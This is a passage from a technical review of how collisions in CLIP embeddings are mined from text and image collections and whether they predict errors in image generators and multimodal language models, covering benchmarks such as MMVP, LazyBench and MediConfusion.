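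The objection is stronger for newer generators. FLUX.1 receives token vectors from T5 and only the pooled embedding from CLIP. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) set that pooled embedding to zero to test its effect. The embedding made a difference in only some cases in FLUX schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, and none in another generator, HiDream-Fast. Where the embedding has no effect, collisions in it can't cause the generator's errors.

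Newer generators also depend less on the context the encoder adds to each word. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position. The new vectors identified the word and its position but contained nothing about the rest of the prompt. A vision-language model compared the resulting images with those from the normal vectors.

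For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, the images from the stripped vectors were at least as good about 65% of the time in most tests. The rate was 4% for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which are older. The newer three generators use a transformer to turn random noise into an image step by step, while the older two use a U-Net, an earlier type of image network. When Spingarn and colleagues gave both types of network the same T5 encoder, the rates were 67.56% for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net.

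Transformer generators can thus often determine on their own how the words of a prompt relate, while U-Nets rely on the encoder for this. The three Stable Diffusion models in MultiMon's evaluation all use U-Nets, so the 80% failure rate comes largely from the type of generator most exposed to collisions. An image made from stripped vectors can still be wrong when it is "at least as good" as one made from normal vectors, because the generator may fail to apply a word like "not" in both cases.

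### Replacing the text encoder

The most direct way to test whether the encoder causes failures is to change it and keep everything else the same. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* compares 27 generators that were trained with the same images, image network and procedure but used 12 different text encoders. GPT-4o scored how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores for six of the ten skills tested. The last encoder, bge-Gemma2, is a language model adapted to produce embeddings, and the generator received an average over all its layers.

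| Skill | CLIP | T5-XXL | bge-Gemma2 | Gain over CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.846 | 0.115 |
| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.782 | 0.174 |
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.787 | 0.175 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.745 | 0.216 |
| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.712 | 0.232 |
| Comparison | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.776 | 0.254 |

The encoder clearly matters. Negation and counting, which are both in MultiMon's list, improved about twice as much as scenes. But the improvements only roughly match the list. Spatial relations collided in CLIP far more often than attributes (89.6% of new pairs against 35.3%), yet the two improved equally. Negation also remained well behind scenes with the best encoder, which suggests that part of the difficulty has another cause.

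CLIP was also the smallest of these encoders, with 354 million parameters against 4.7 billion for T5-XXL and about 9 billion for bge-Gemma2, and it can't read past 77 tokens. Its low scores may therefore be partly due to its size and prompt limit, as well as to collisions. A comparison within one language model, Mistral-7B, avoids this problem. When the generator received an average over all of Mistral's layers instead of only the last layer, its score rose from 0.576 to 0.699 for counting and from 0.524 to 0.630 for negation. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the change in which layers' output the generator received.

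Park and colleagues repaired CLIP's text encoder and put it back into an existing generator. They wrote 229,000 captions that correctly state what an image lacks, such as an expected object. They trained only the text encoder on these captions, so that the new text embeddings would stay compatible with systems built on the old ones. On a test of whether captions correctly say that an object is present or absent, accuracy rose from 67% to 80% for the size of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1 uses.

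They then put the repaired encoder, NegationCLIP, into two generators without retraining them. On 107 prompts with a negation, the share of images that showed the subject and left out the excluded item rose from 0.295 to 0.449 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 0.308 to 0.421 in Stable Diffusion XL. CoN-CLIP, an earlier attempt at repair, was no better than the original encoder at telling presence from absence, and it lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's score to 0.243. Images improved only with the encoder that had improved at this task, as one would expect if the encoder were a cause of the failures. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its own repaired encoder gave the best results on negation, and CoN-CLIP again did worse than the original.

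The size of Park and colleagues' gain is uncertain because they used a vision-language model called mPLUG to judge the images. On their own images, Elfatairy and colleagues found very low agreement between mPLUG and human judges, with a score of 16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Individual people scored 65.6 against the majority of the other annotators. Random errors by mPLUG would tend to hide a real improvement rather than create one, but systematic errors could do either.

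Elfatairy and colleagues also tested NegationCLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found almost no effect. Overall accuracy went from 14.5% to 14.9%, and accuracy on a single negated statement from 44.1% to 44.3%. They caution that the two runs used different guidance scales, which set how strongly the prompt steers the image. The kind of negation may matter more. Their prompts negate colours, materials and relations, as in "the backpack is not above the parking meter", while 147,000 of the 229,000 captions used to train NegationCLIP were about missing objects. This training may have taught the encoder to handle missing objects without helping much with other kinds of negation.

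These experiments show that the text encoder is one cause of the errors, at least in U-Net generators, but that correcting it doesn't remove them. The encoder can also help predict errors without being the best place to fix them. *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (Wu and Summa, 2026) uses text encoders alone to build an index that separates common combinations of objects and attributes from rare ones before any image is generated. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, however, the part of the image network where the risk was easiest to detect was not the part where intervening helped most. A mined collision could likewise help predict an error that has another cause.

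### One component in many systems

Tong and colleagues argue that developers should test widely reused components more rigorously than others, because a component's errors appear in every product built on it. Researchers call this reliance on shared components algorithmic monoculture. Someone who runs into an error in one image generator can't avoid it by switching to another if both use CLIP. Shared components also help evaluators, because one search of CLIP's text encoder yields test prompts for every system that contains it, including new ones. Two of the generators in the paper came out within two weeks of its writing.

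They also warn that such errors are hard to fix afterwards, because most systems would need retraining to work with corrected embeddings. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic, since their encoder improved two generators without retraining. With this encoder, however, Stable Diffusion XL's score on general prompts fell from 0.849 to 0.802.

The evidence for monoculture is weaker than the 80% failure rate suggests. The human evaluation gave each pair to only one generator, so it didn't measure whether the same pair fails in several. Tong and colleagues support that claim with selected examples, and they infer, without confirmation from the company, that Midjourney uses CLIP. The results for DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 also complicate the claim, because a shared CLIP encoder can't explain why a generator built on T5 fails on the same prompts. Similar training data could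 explain it, and the monoculture research that Tong and colleagues cite covers that case too. To separate the two explanations, one could run the same pairs through many generators and check whether those with the same encoder fail together more often than those with different encoders.

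## How are colliding images found in an image collection?

*Eyes Wide Shut?* adapts MultiMon's search to images, using a vision-only model as the reference encoder. This automatic search produces only pairs of images. People then selected 150 pairs and wrote a question about each, and GPT-4 grouped the questions into nine types. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), therefore reflects human choices as well as CLIP's weaknesses.

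### The two thresholds

The search covers ImageNet, a collection of photographs with object labels, and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. The vision-only encoder is DINOv2, in a version with the same basic design as the CLIP image encoder (both are of the type ViT-L/14). A mined pair meets two conditions:

- Its cosine similarity in CLIP is above 0.95.
- Its cosine similarity in DINOv2 is below 0.6.

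Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. So when the embeddings are scaled to length 1, a mined pair's CLIP embeddings are less than 0.32 apart and its DINOv2 embeddings are more than 0.89 apart.

These distances aren't directly comparable, because encoders differ in how similar they make images in general. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a small CLIP with a small DINO, an encoder from the same family as DINOv2, both trained on the same ten million images. Pictures of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.713 in this CLIP and 0.877 in this DINO. For pictures of simple patterns, such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 and 0.478. A limit of 0.6 in this DINO would therefore probably exclude most pairs of letters and admit most pairs of patterns. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and Sepehri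 and colleagues chose 0.9 and 0.75 for their radiology version of the rule.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't report how many pairs met both conditions, but the number was probably large. ImageNet's main training set has 1.28 million images, which form about 820 billion pairs. If the search compared them all and one pair in a million collided, ImageNet alone would yield about 800,000 collisions, more than 5,000 for every pair in MMVP. Both of MultiMon's text corpora had higher collision rates than that.

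### What the reference encoder reveals and misses

Images with a high CLIP similarity are often duplicates. *CAST* (2024), which also samples pairs of similar images, discards pairs with a CLIP similarity of 0.95 or more because they include identical and near-identical images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* searches in that range, so it needs a second encoder to remove the duplicates.

The second encoder is vision-only because CLIP learned from captions, and captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing. Another encoder trained on captions would probably lack many of the same details, so the search would miss those collisions. DINOv2 learned from images without labels or text. According to *DINOv2* (2023), its features capture the parts of objects and the geometry of scenes.

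However, DINOv2 also misses some differences between images. It is trained to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) points out that this makes its embeddings insensitive to such alterations. CLIP's training alters images very little, and captions that mention orientation or viewpoint encourage its encoder to preserve that information.

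DINOv2 is likely to miss differences between left and right, because this kind of training commonly mirrors images. Liu and colleagues found their DINO model less sensitive to changes in orientation than their CLIP model. *Chirality in Action* (2025) found that DINOv2's features change less when an object moves horizontally than when it moves vertically. If two photographs differed only in the direction a dog was facing, DINOv2 might well give them similar embeddings, and the rule would discard the pair even if CLIP gave both images the same embedding.

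Yet MMVP does contain a question about which way a dog is facing. The two photographs probably also differ in other ways, such as the background, that bring their DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. A low DINOv2 similarity therefore doesn't show that DINOv2 captures the difference the question is about. Pairs with a single small difference usually have a high DINOv2 similarity, so the threshold tends to exclude them. As a result, the images in an MMVP pair tend to differ in several ways.

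Reversing the rule exposes some differences that the reference encoder misses. Liu and colleagues searched their training images for pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in CLIP and below 0.5 in DINO, and then for the opposite. The reversed search returned pairs with similar colours and visual styles that CLIP placed far apart. Neither search can find a difference that both encoders miss, because each search requires the encoders to disagree.

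### From a mined pair to a question

Images 99 and 100 of MMVP each show an elephant. The search only identified the pair, which met both thresholds. Someone then compared the images by eye and noticed that the elephant has short tusks in image 99 and long tusks in image 100. This difference became the question "Does the elephant have long or short tusks?"

According to lmms-lab-eval's *MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) Benchmark*, a corrected copy of the dataset, the original answer key swapped these two answers. The key also swapped the answers for a pair of images of an elderly person, one standing and one sitting. A model that answered both pairs correctly would have received no credit for either. The two pairs make up 1.3% of the benchmark, so the errors have little effect on a model's overall score.

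Applying this process to all 150 pairs gives 300 questions. The questions are deliberately simple and unambiguous, and four volunteers answered 95.7% of them correctly on average. To enter MMVP, a mined pair needed a difference that a person could spot, name and turn into a question with two clear answers. Pairs that differed mainly in texture or lighting would rarely qualify. *Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't say how many mined pairs people examined or why they rejected the others, so we can't tell from MMVP what share of CLIP's image collisions involve a difference that matters.

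### The nine visual patterns

To find out what the pairs had in common, the researchers gave GPT-4 the 300 questions with their answer options. The prompt explained that they were analysing an image embedding model and asked for general patterns that the model struggles with. GPT-4's answers led to nine patterns.

| Pattern | What the questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way something is facing or moving, such as a dog or a school bus |
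| Presence of specific features | Whether the image contains a certain element |
| State and condition | The state of something, such as whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet |
| Quantity and count | How many objects or features there are |
| Positional and relational context | Where things are in relation to each other and their surroundings |
| Colour and appearance | The colour of an object or element |
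| Structural and physical characteristics | The physical attributes and structure of an object |
| Text | Writing or symbols in the image |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photograph was taken from |

Several of these, including quantity, presence, spatial relations and state, match patterns that GPT-4 found among CLIP's text collisions. Orientation, viewpoint and text in the image are new.

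The evidence for the image patterns is less direct. MultiMon gave GPT-4 the mined sentences, while here GPT-4 read questions that people had written after looking at the mined images. If the writers found it easiest to ask about counts and colours, these would become patterns whether or not they were common among the collisions. One test would be to have people write questions about random pairs of images and give those questions to GPT-4. If it produced a similar list, that would suggest the nine patterns mostly describe the kinds of questions people ask about pictures.

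A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP models directly on these patterns. The researchers turned some of the questions into short descriptions, and a model must match both images of a pair to the right descriptions. Each pattern has 15 pairs, for a total of 135. The researchers added questions where MMVP had too few for a pattern, so the equal numbers don't indicate how common each pattern is. *un$^2$CLIP* (2025) also describes the pairs as adversarial to the original CLIP, meaning that the search chose them because that model embeds them alike. This selection partly explains the original CLIP's low scores on MMVP-VLM, and other encoders may do better simply because the pairs weren't chosen to make them fail.

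### Other ways to find the pairs

In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) selected colliding images by eye, without a reference encoder of their own. They took pairs of images from ImageNet and MMVP with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, where the upper limit removes the closest duplicates, and kept those that looked clearly different. They used these pairs to build LazyBench, which tests whether models fail easy questions about details they can describe correctly. People can notice differences that DINOv2 misses, such as a mirrored pose, but they can look at only a tiny fraction of the pairs in a large collection.

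Zhao and colleagues then wrote yes/no questions about the differences and used the web version of GPT-4V to filter for questions that models were likely to get wrong. For each of the 101 images they kept, they added a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request for a description, all about the same detail, for a total of 404 questions. Because GPT-4V's errors influenced which questions were included, LazyBench can't show how often a pair with high CLIP similarity leads to an error. *Eyes Wide Shut?* describes no such filter for MMVP.

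Existing answers to questions about the images can also replace the reference encoder. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses charts, diagrams and mathematical figures that come with questions and answers. It pairs two images if the same question has a different correct answer for each and their similarity is at least 0.85 in Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent encoder. If the answers are right, the images must differ in a way that matters for the question, which a low DINOv2 similarity can't guarantee. GPT-5.4 then removed unrelated pairs and pairs with labelling errors, leaving 6,300 of more than 200,000 candidates, or about 3%. Most of an automatic search's output may therefore fail a closer check, though the share could be quite different for photographs.

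*Unveiling Glitches* (Ranjan, Wen and Bhat, 2024) compared rankings instead of similarity values. For each photograph in Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned images, the researchers retrieved the ten most similar photographs according to CLIP and the ten according to DINOv2. They treated large disagreements between the two lists as possible failures of CLIP. Rankings avoid the problem that similarity values have different scales in different encoders. But every image has ten nearest neighbours, even one that resembles nothing else in the collection, so some of the pairs found this way may not be close in CLIP.

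Ranjan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the captions from these cases, with a prompt much like MultiMon's. Such a prompt presents every case as an encoder error, which may have led GPT-3.5 to report a failure where there was none. GPT-3.5 also received only the longest caption for each photograph, so it couldn't name a difference that those captions left out.

A second method altered the photographs, for example by rotating them or removing the colour, and checked how CLIP's ten best-matching captions changed. The two methods together led to a list of 14 faults, such as confusing action with stillness and misjudging the direction of movement. Some of these faults are doubtful. For instance, CLIP's "hallucination of water-like features" was common after a distortion that makes the picture wavy, and a wavy background may really look like water.

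### Training on colliding images

If the reference encoder leads to more informative pairs, those pairs might also be more useful for training. Yang, Yu and Wei (2026) tested this in *Learning to Group and Order* with a jigsaw task. They cut two images into four pieces each and shuffled the eight pieces together. The multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to sort the pieces by image and put each set in order. A program made the puzzles from COCO photographs and could check the answers, so training needed no human labels.

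The training began with 400 steps on random pairs of images, followed by 600 steps on harder pairs. In one version, the harder pairs were nearest neighbours in CLIP. In another, a program started from images close in CLIP and ranked them by the score

score = CLIP similarity − λ × DINOv2 similarity

where λ sets how strongly a high DINOv2 similarity counts against a pair. Suppose that one candidate has similarities of 0.90 in CLIP and 0.80 in DINOv2, and another has 0.88 and 0.40. With λ at 0.5, their scores are 0.50 and 0.68, so the second pair ranks higher although it is slightly less similar in CLIP. Yang and colleagues call the pairs chosen this way CLIP-blind, but the score has no fixed thresholds, so they may be less extreme than the pairs in MMVP.

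The table gives the average scores on 14 benchmarks, none of which uses the jigsaw task.

| Type of benchmark | Number | Before training | Random pairs only | Close in CLIP | Close in CLIP, far apart in DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail and perception | 4 | 70.41 | 74.88 | 74.64 | 74.47 |
| Spatial understanding | 5 | 55.40 | 59.83 | 61.01 | 62.26 |
| Composition | 1 | 61.59 | 62.56 | 62.12 | 63.17 |
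| General | 2 | 55.42 | 56.39 | 56.56 | 56.20 |
| Other | 2 | 31.71 | 34.34 | 33.58 | 33.54 |
| All | 14 | 56.75 | 60.19 | 60.43 | 60.85 |

The CLIP-blind pairs gave the highest average, 0.42 points above pairs that were merely close in CLIP. Most of the improvement came from the jigsaw task, since even random pairs raised the average by 3.44 points. The advantage of the CLIP-blind pairs comes entirely from the five spatial benchmarks. On the other nine, the pairs that were merely close in CLIP did slightly better, averaging 60.11 against 60.06.

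The choice of pairs changed the average by 0.42 points, about as much as the last 200 training steps did. When Yang and colleagues used 400 steps of CLIP-blind pairs instead of 600, the average was 60.40. They report one average for each setting, and chance variation between training runs could explain the 0.42-point difference.

Yang and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours in CLIP may share a general subject but still be easy to tell apart by colour or texture, while CLIP-blind pairs require a closer comparison of local details. This explanation is not fully convincing, because if DINOv2 responds to local appearance, images that are far apart in DINOv2 should have pieces that are easier to tell apart. Another possibility is that the DINOv2 term removes near-duplicates, whose pieces can be almost impossible to sort. The benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right.

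Yang and colleagues also tried pairs chosen without CLIP, which were close in DINOv2 but far apart in MAE, another vision-only encoder, trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The average score was 60.49, about the same as for pairs chosen only for being close in CLIP and 0.36 points below the CLIP-blind pairs. The DINOv2–MAE pairs did worse on spatial understanding but better on the general and other benchmarks. Any benefit may therefore come from choosing pairs on which two encoders disagree, whether or not one of them is CLIP.

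## Do colliding images predict errors in multimodal language models?

Multimodal language models have failed on most of the colliding pairs in the two main benchmarks, MMVP for ordinary photographs and MediConfusion for radiology. Many scored no better than a model that can't tell the two images apart. But both benchmarks contain only colliding pairs, so they can't show how much a collision raises the risk of an error. Comparisons across question types, across encoders, and between models with and without a second encoder give some support for a link, though less than the published correlations suggest.

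### Pairs of photographs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested models from late 2023 on MMVP's 150 pairs. Each model received one question and its image at a time, never both images of a pair together. OpenAI's GPT-4V had the highest pair accuracy, 38.7%. Google's Gemini was the only other model above 25%, the highest expected score for a model that can't see the images. LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, scored 24.7%, and InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard also scored below 25%.

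People did far better. They answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they must have been right about both images in at least 91.4% of pairs.

The researchers attribute the errors to vision rather than to the language model, because GPT-4V's score changed little when they altered the answer format. It scored 40.3% with the two options swapped and 37.3% with the options numbered instead of lettered. These results make it unlikely that the model favored the first option or a particular letter. The language model could still favor an answer for its content, such as that a butterfly's wings are open, because neither change would affect that tendency.

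The larger gap is that MMVP has no control group. For text collisions, Tong and colleagues could compare MultiMon's 80% failure rate with 20.5% for control pairs. The equivalent for MMVP would be image pairs that CLIP embeds far apart, with the same kinds of question, such as which way a dog is facing. LLaVA-1.5 failed on 75.3% of MMVP's pairs. If it also failed on 70% of such control pairs, collisions would barely help predict which pairs it gets wrong, and the difficulty would lie in the questions. If it failed on 30%, collisions would be useful for predicting its errors.

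Scores on other benchmarks can't replace this control. LLaVA-1.5 scores 80.0 on VQAv2, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs. A model that gets 80% of individual questions right would get 64% of pairs right if its errors were independent, far more than 24.7%. But VQAv2's questions are about different things, and LLaVA-1.5's training data included VQAv2.

### Different questions about the same detail

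LazyBench, which Zhao and colleagues built from images with a CLIP similarity of 0.96 to 0.99, tests whether a model that fails a question has missed the detail. GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly but described the same details correctly for 84.2% of the images. Its description was right in 30 of the 40 cases where its yes/no answer was wrong. LLaVA-1.5 did worse, with 34.7% of yes/no answers and 48.5% of descriptions correct, but it too described the detail correctly in about half of the cases where it failed the yes/no question.

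A model that can describe a detail must have received some information about it, so the wrong answers on these images can't simply be the result of an encoder that removed the detail. When Zhao and colleagues asked for the description before the yes/no answer, accuracy on the yes/no questions rose to 71.3% for GPT-4o and from 28.7% to 52.5% for GPT-4V.

The gap between the two tasks is probably exaggerated, because the correct answer to every yes/no question in LazyBench is "no". A model that tends to agree would fail these questions however well it interpreted the image. Zhao and colleagues excluded the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 because it tended to answer "yes" to everything. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and GPT-4o scored 78.2% on them, much closer to its 84.2% for descriptions. GPT-4V's low score is also partly due to how the benchmark was built, because its errors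 determined which images were included.

Zhao and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 yes/no questions about ordinary photographs from VQAv2. It answered 192 wrong (19%), compared with 65% on LazyBench, and in 79 of those 192 cases (41%) it could describe the relevant detail correctly. LazyBench's selection by GPT-4V's errors and its all-"no" answers could account for much of the gap in error rates, so the gap is limited evidence that collisions matter. The VQAv2 results do show that a model can contradict its own descriptions on images that weren't chosen because they collide.

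### Types of question

If CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the systems built on it, those systems should do worst on the visual patterns that CLIP handles worst. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this by comparing, across its nine patterns, CLIP's score at matching images to descriptions in MMVP-VLM with each multimodal model's score on the corresponding MMVP questions. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.79 for Bard, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.71 for InstructBLIP and 0.31 for GPT-4V.

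Each of these correlations is computed from only nine points. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5's 0.87 and about 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP's 0.71. GPT-4V's 0.31 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

The points are also noisy, since each pattern in MMVP-VLM has only 15 pairs. The table shows how many pairs in each pattern were matched correctly by two versions of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, one that takes 224×224-pixel images and one that takes 336×336. The last column gives the highest score for each pattern among the ten CLIP-type models in the study.

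| Pattern | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| State and condition | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Positional and relational context | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Text | 1 | 1 | 4 |
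| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| All (of 135) | 26 | 27 | |

The two versions have almost the same total, but their scores across the nine patterns have a correlation of only 0.21, lower than that between CLIP and GPT-4V. Since the correlation is so low even between two versions of one encoder, the 0.87 between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 is surprisingly high and may be partly due to chance.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't specify which version of CLIP it used for the correlations. In the 224-pixel version's scores, colour alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation between patterns. A high correlation with those scores would mostly mean that LLaVA-1.5, like CLIP, did well on colour.

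A shared encoder is only one possible reason for a correlation. Bard's correlation is higher than InstructBLIP's, although InstructBLIP contains CLIP and Google had not published what Bard used. The researchers take this as a sign that CLIP's limits affect closed models too, but colour may also be easier than orientation for almost any system that learns from captioned images. To separate the two explanations, one would need to test models built on encoders with different strengths and check whether each model's performance correlates most strongly with that of its own encoder.

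### Whole encoders

On MMVP-VLM, OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP, the model used to mine the pairs, matched both images correctly in 19.3% of pairs, where independent guesses would give 25%. The best model tested was DFN ViT-H/14, a CLIP-type model trained on more carefully filtered data, with 39.3%. SigLIP scored 37.8%. MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same size and design as OpenAI's model but different training data, scored 23.7%. The pairs weren't chosen to make MetaCLIP fail, so selection can't be the whole reason for the low scores.

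Neither a larger model nor a higher resolution reliably improved scores. The largest model, EVA02, has five billion parameters and scored 33.3%, less than DFN with one billion. DFN fell to 34.8% at a higher resolution. *Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that scaling helped with only two patterns, colour and state. But the study didn't include multimodal language models built on the better encoders, so these scores don't show whether a better encoder would lead to fewer errors on MMVP.

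Later studies have looked for measurements of an encoder that predict the scores of the models built on it. In *MIEB*, Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025) turned sentences into images of text and had each encoder embed them. An encoder scored well if the similarities between its embeddings matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning. This is close to a test for collisions, because an encoder loses points for giving nearly the same embedding to sentences with different meanings.

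Scores on this test correlated with published results for multimodal language models that use the same encoders. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 for OCRBench (a reading test), 0.84 to 0.92 for MMVP, and 0.61 to 0.66 for the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench (a test of spatial understanding). Only one of MMVP's nine patterns is about text, so its high correlation probably reflects the general quality of the encoders more than any particular collision.

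On the English versions of the test, the vision-only encoders DINOv2 and MoCo v3 scored 13 and 14 out of 100, while the best CLIP-type encoder scored 72. If the comparison included both kinds of encoder, the gap between them could also produce much of the correlation. Including both would also weaken the idea that collisions cause MMVP's errors, because the models built on DINOv2 would be among the weaker ones even though DINOv2 embeds every MMVP pair far apart.

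The largest study of this kind is *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Its researchers combined 70 encoders with three small language models, trained all 210 combinations in the same way, and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks, which don't include MMVP. They then tried to predict these averages without training anything. One method starts from n images with captions. For each image i, it finds the k images with the most similar embeddings (the set Vᵢ) and the k images whose captions are most similar according to the language model (the set Tᵢ). The encoder's score is the average overlap between the two sets:

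score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

With one unprocessed vector per image and k set to 100, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.194 with the benchmark averages, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The same method reached 0.36 to 0.47 in the study's main comparison, which limited the computation each method could use. The weak result was largely due to how similarity was measured. Embeddings often vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest, and those few directions then dominate the cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If 10 is the average value of the first number across all images, subtracting it from that number leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

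The researchers whitened the vectors, subtracting the average and rescaling every direction by its spread, which raised the rank correlation from 0.194 to 0.782. Also comparing images patch by patch raised it to 0.850. Collision mining uses the unprocessed cosine between single vectors, so these results suggest that a different similarity measure might find pairs that predict errors better. The evidence is indirect, because the overlap score depends on each image's 100 nearest neighbours, while mining looks for rare extremes.

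Even a good measure of the encoder leaves out the effect of the language model. Each of the three language models did best with a different encoder. The highest average was 54.97 with Qwen2.5 and 45.93 with SmolLM2, a language model of about the same size. Neither this study nor MIEB counted collisions. One could mine a fixed set of images for collisions with each of the 70 encoders, then check whether the encoders with more collisions lead to weaker models.

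### Radiology images

MediConfusion applies the method to radiology. Sepehri and colleagues drew random image pairs from ROCO, a collection of about 80,000 captioned radiology images from medical articles. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and texts, and at most 0.75 in DINOv2.

Only specialists could describe the differences between such images, and having radiologists do this for many pairs would have cost too much, so GPT-4 wrote the questions. It received the two captions without the images and had to write one question with two answer options and a different correct answer for each image. Sepehri and colleagues had already removed images with captions under 100 characters, which would have given GPT-4 little information.

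A radiologist then rated each question from 1 to 10 for correctness, clinical relevance and language, and revised the wording. A pair entered the benchmark only if both of its questions scored at least 5. The 176 pairs that remained cover areas such as the brain, the spine and the blood vessels.

Pair accuracy, which Sepehri and colleagues call set accuracy, was below 25% for 12 of the 13 models. They also report a confusion score, the share of pairs in which the model gave the same answer for both images, excluding pairs with an invalid answer. A model that never changes its answer within a pair scores 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

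The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, estimates how often a model was right about both images when it gave them different answers. The estimates are approximate because some of the published figures aren't exactly consistent with each other.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Individual accuracy | Confusion score | Both right when answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55% | 61.93% | 67.05% | 90% |
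| OpenAI o1 | 21.59% | 57.95% | 72.99% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.89% | 51.14% | 58.52% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 56.25% | 75.00% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 16.48% | 54.26% | 75.57% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.52% | 50.85% | 84.09% | 54% |
| RadFM (medical) | 5.68% | 48.58% | 85.80% | 40% |
| Random guessing | 25.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash got 52 pairs right, only eight more than expected from guessing. Pair accuracy alone doesn't show that the model gave different answers for the two images in only about 60 pairs, and that nearly all of those were right. It could evidently tell the images apart in some pairs and defaulted to a preferred answer in the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest confusion score in the table, but when its answers differed, they were right only about half the time. Its answers changed with the image without tracking the detail being tested.

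### Why models without BiomedCLIP fail too

A collision in BiomedCLIP should directly affect only systems that contain BiomedCLIP. Among the models tested, Sepehri and colleagues name only LLaVA-Med as using it. RadFM, a medical model with no CLIP-type encoder, still gave the same answer in 86% of pairs. They conclude that the weakness is more general than CLIP's training method.

Different encoders may collide on the same image pairs. Sepehri and colleagues expect pairs that collide in BiomedCLIP to collide in the original CLIP too, because BiomedCLIP's training makes it better at distinguishing medical images. This is plausible, but they don't report the pairs' similarities in CLIP or any other model's encoder.

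The questions may also be hard for reasons unrelated to encoding. A model may encode the difference between two scans and still fail to identify which one shows a cyst. *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (Liu, Pan et al., 2025) compared general and medical models on other medical benchmarks. The large general models matched or beat the medical ones on several benchmarks, so specialised training doesn't guarantee better answers. The models also did consistently worse on reasoning than on understanding, so a model can fall short at the reasoning stage.

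The wording of the instructions had a large effect on at least one model. Sepehri and colleagues tried 11 versions of the same instructions. GPT-4o's average pair accuracy stayed between 17% and 20%, but InstructBLIP's ranged from 1.3% to 12.1%. InstructBLIP's encoder and the images were the same each time, so the encoder can't explain that variation.

A control group would help here as well. The same pipeline could generate questions for pairs with low BiomedCLIP similarity, and a radiologist could review them the same way. Sepehri and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They also don't report how many of the questions a radiologist would answer correctly without seeing the captions, so MediConfusion has no human score to compare with the 95.7% on MMVP.

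Newer scores exist, but for the same generation of models. Patel and Patel (2026), in *DoubleTake*, gave each model three reference images to compare with the image in question, and combined the resulting answers by confidence. If both images of a pair got the same answer, or if either answer was uncertain, a further step showed the model both images together and let it revise its answers. Pair accuracy rose from 29.55% to 43.75% for Gemini 2.0 and from 18.75% to 27.84% for GPT-4o. (Patel and Patel call the first model Gemini 2.0 Pro, but its starting scores are identical to those that Sepehri and colleagues give for Gemini 2.0 Flash.)

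The improvement in pair accuracy is smaller than it looks, since Gemini's individual accuracy rose by only 2.3 points and GPT-4o's fell by 1.1. A model that gives the same answer to both images of a pair gets one right and one wrong. If it then changes one answer at random, it gets either both right or both wrong. Over many pairs, this raises its pair accuracy but leaves its individual accuracy the same.

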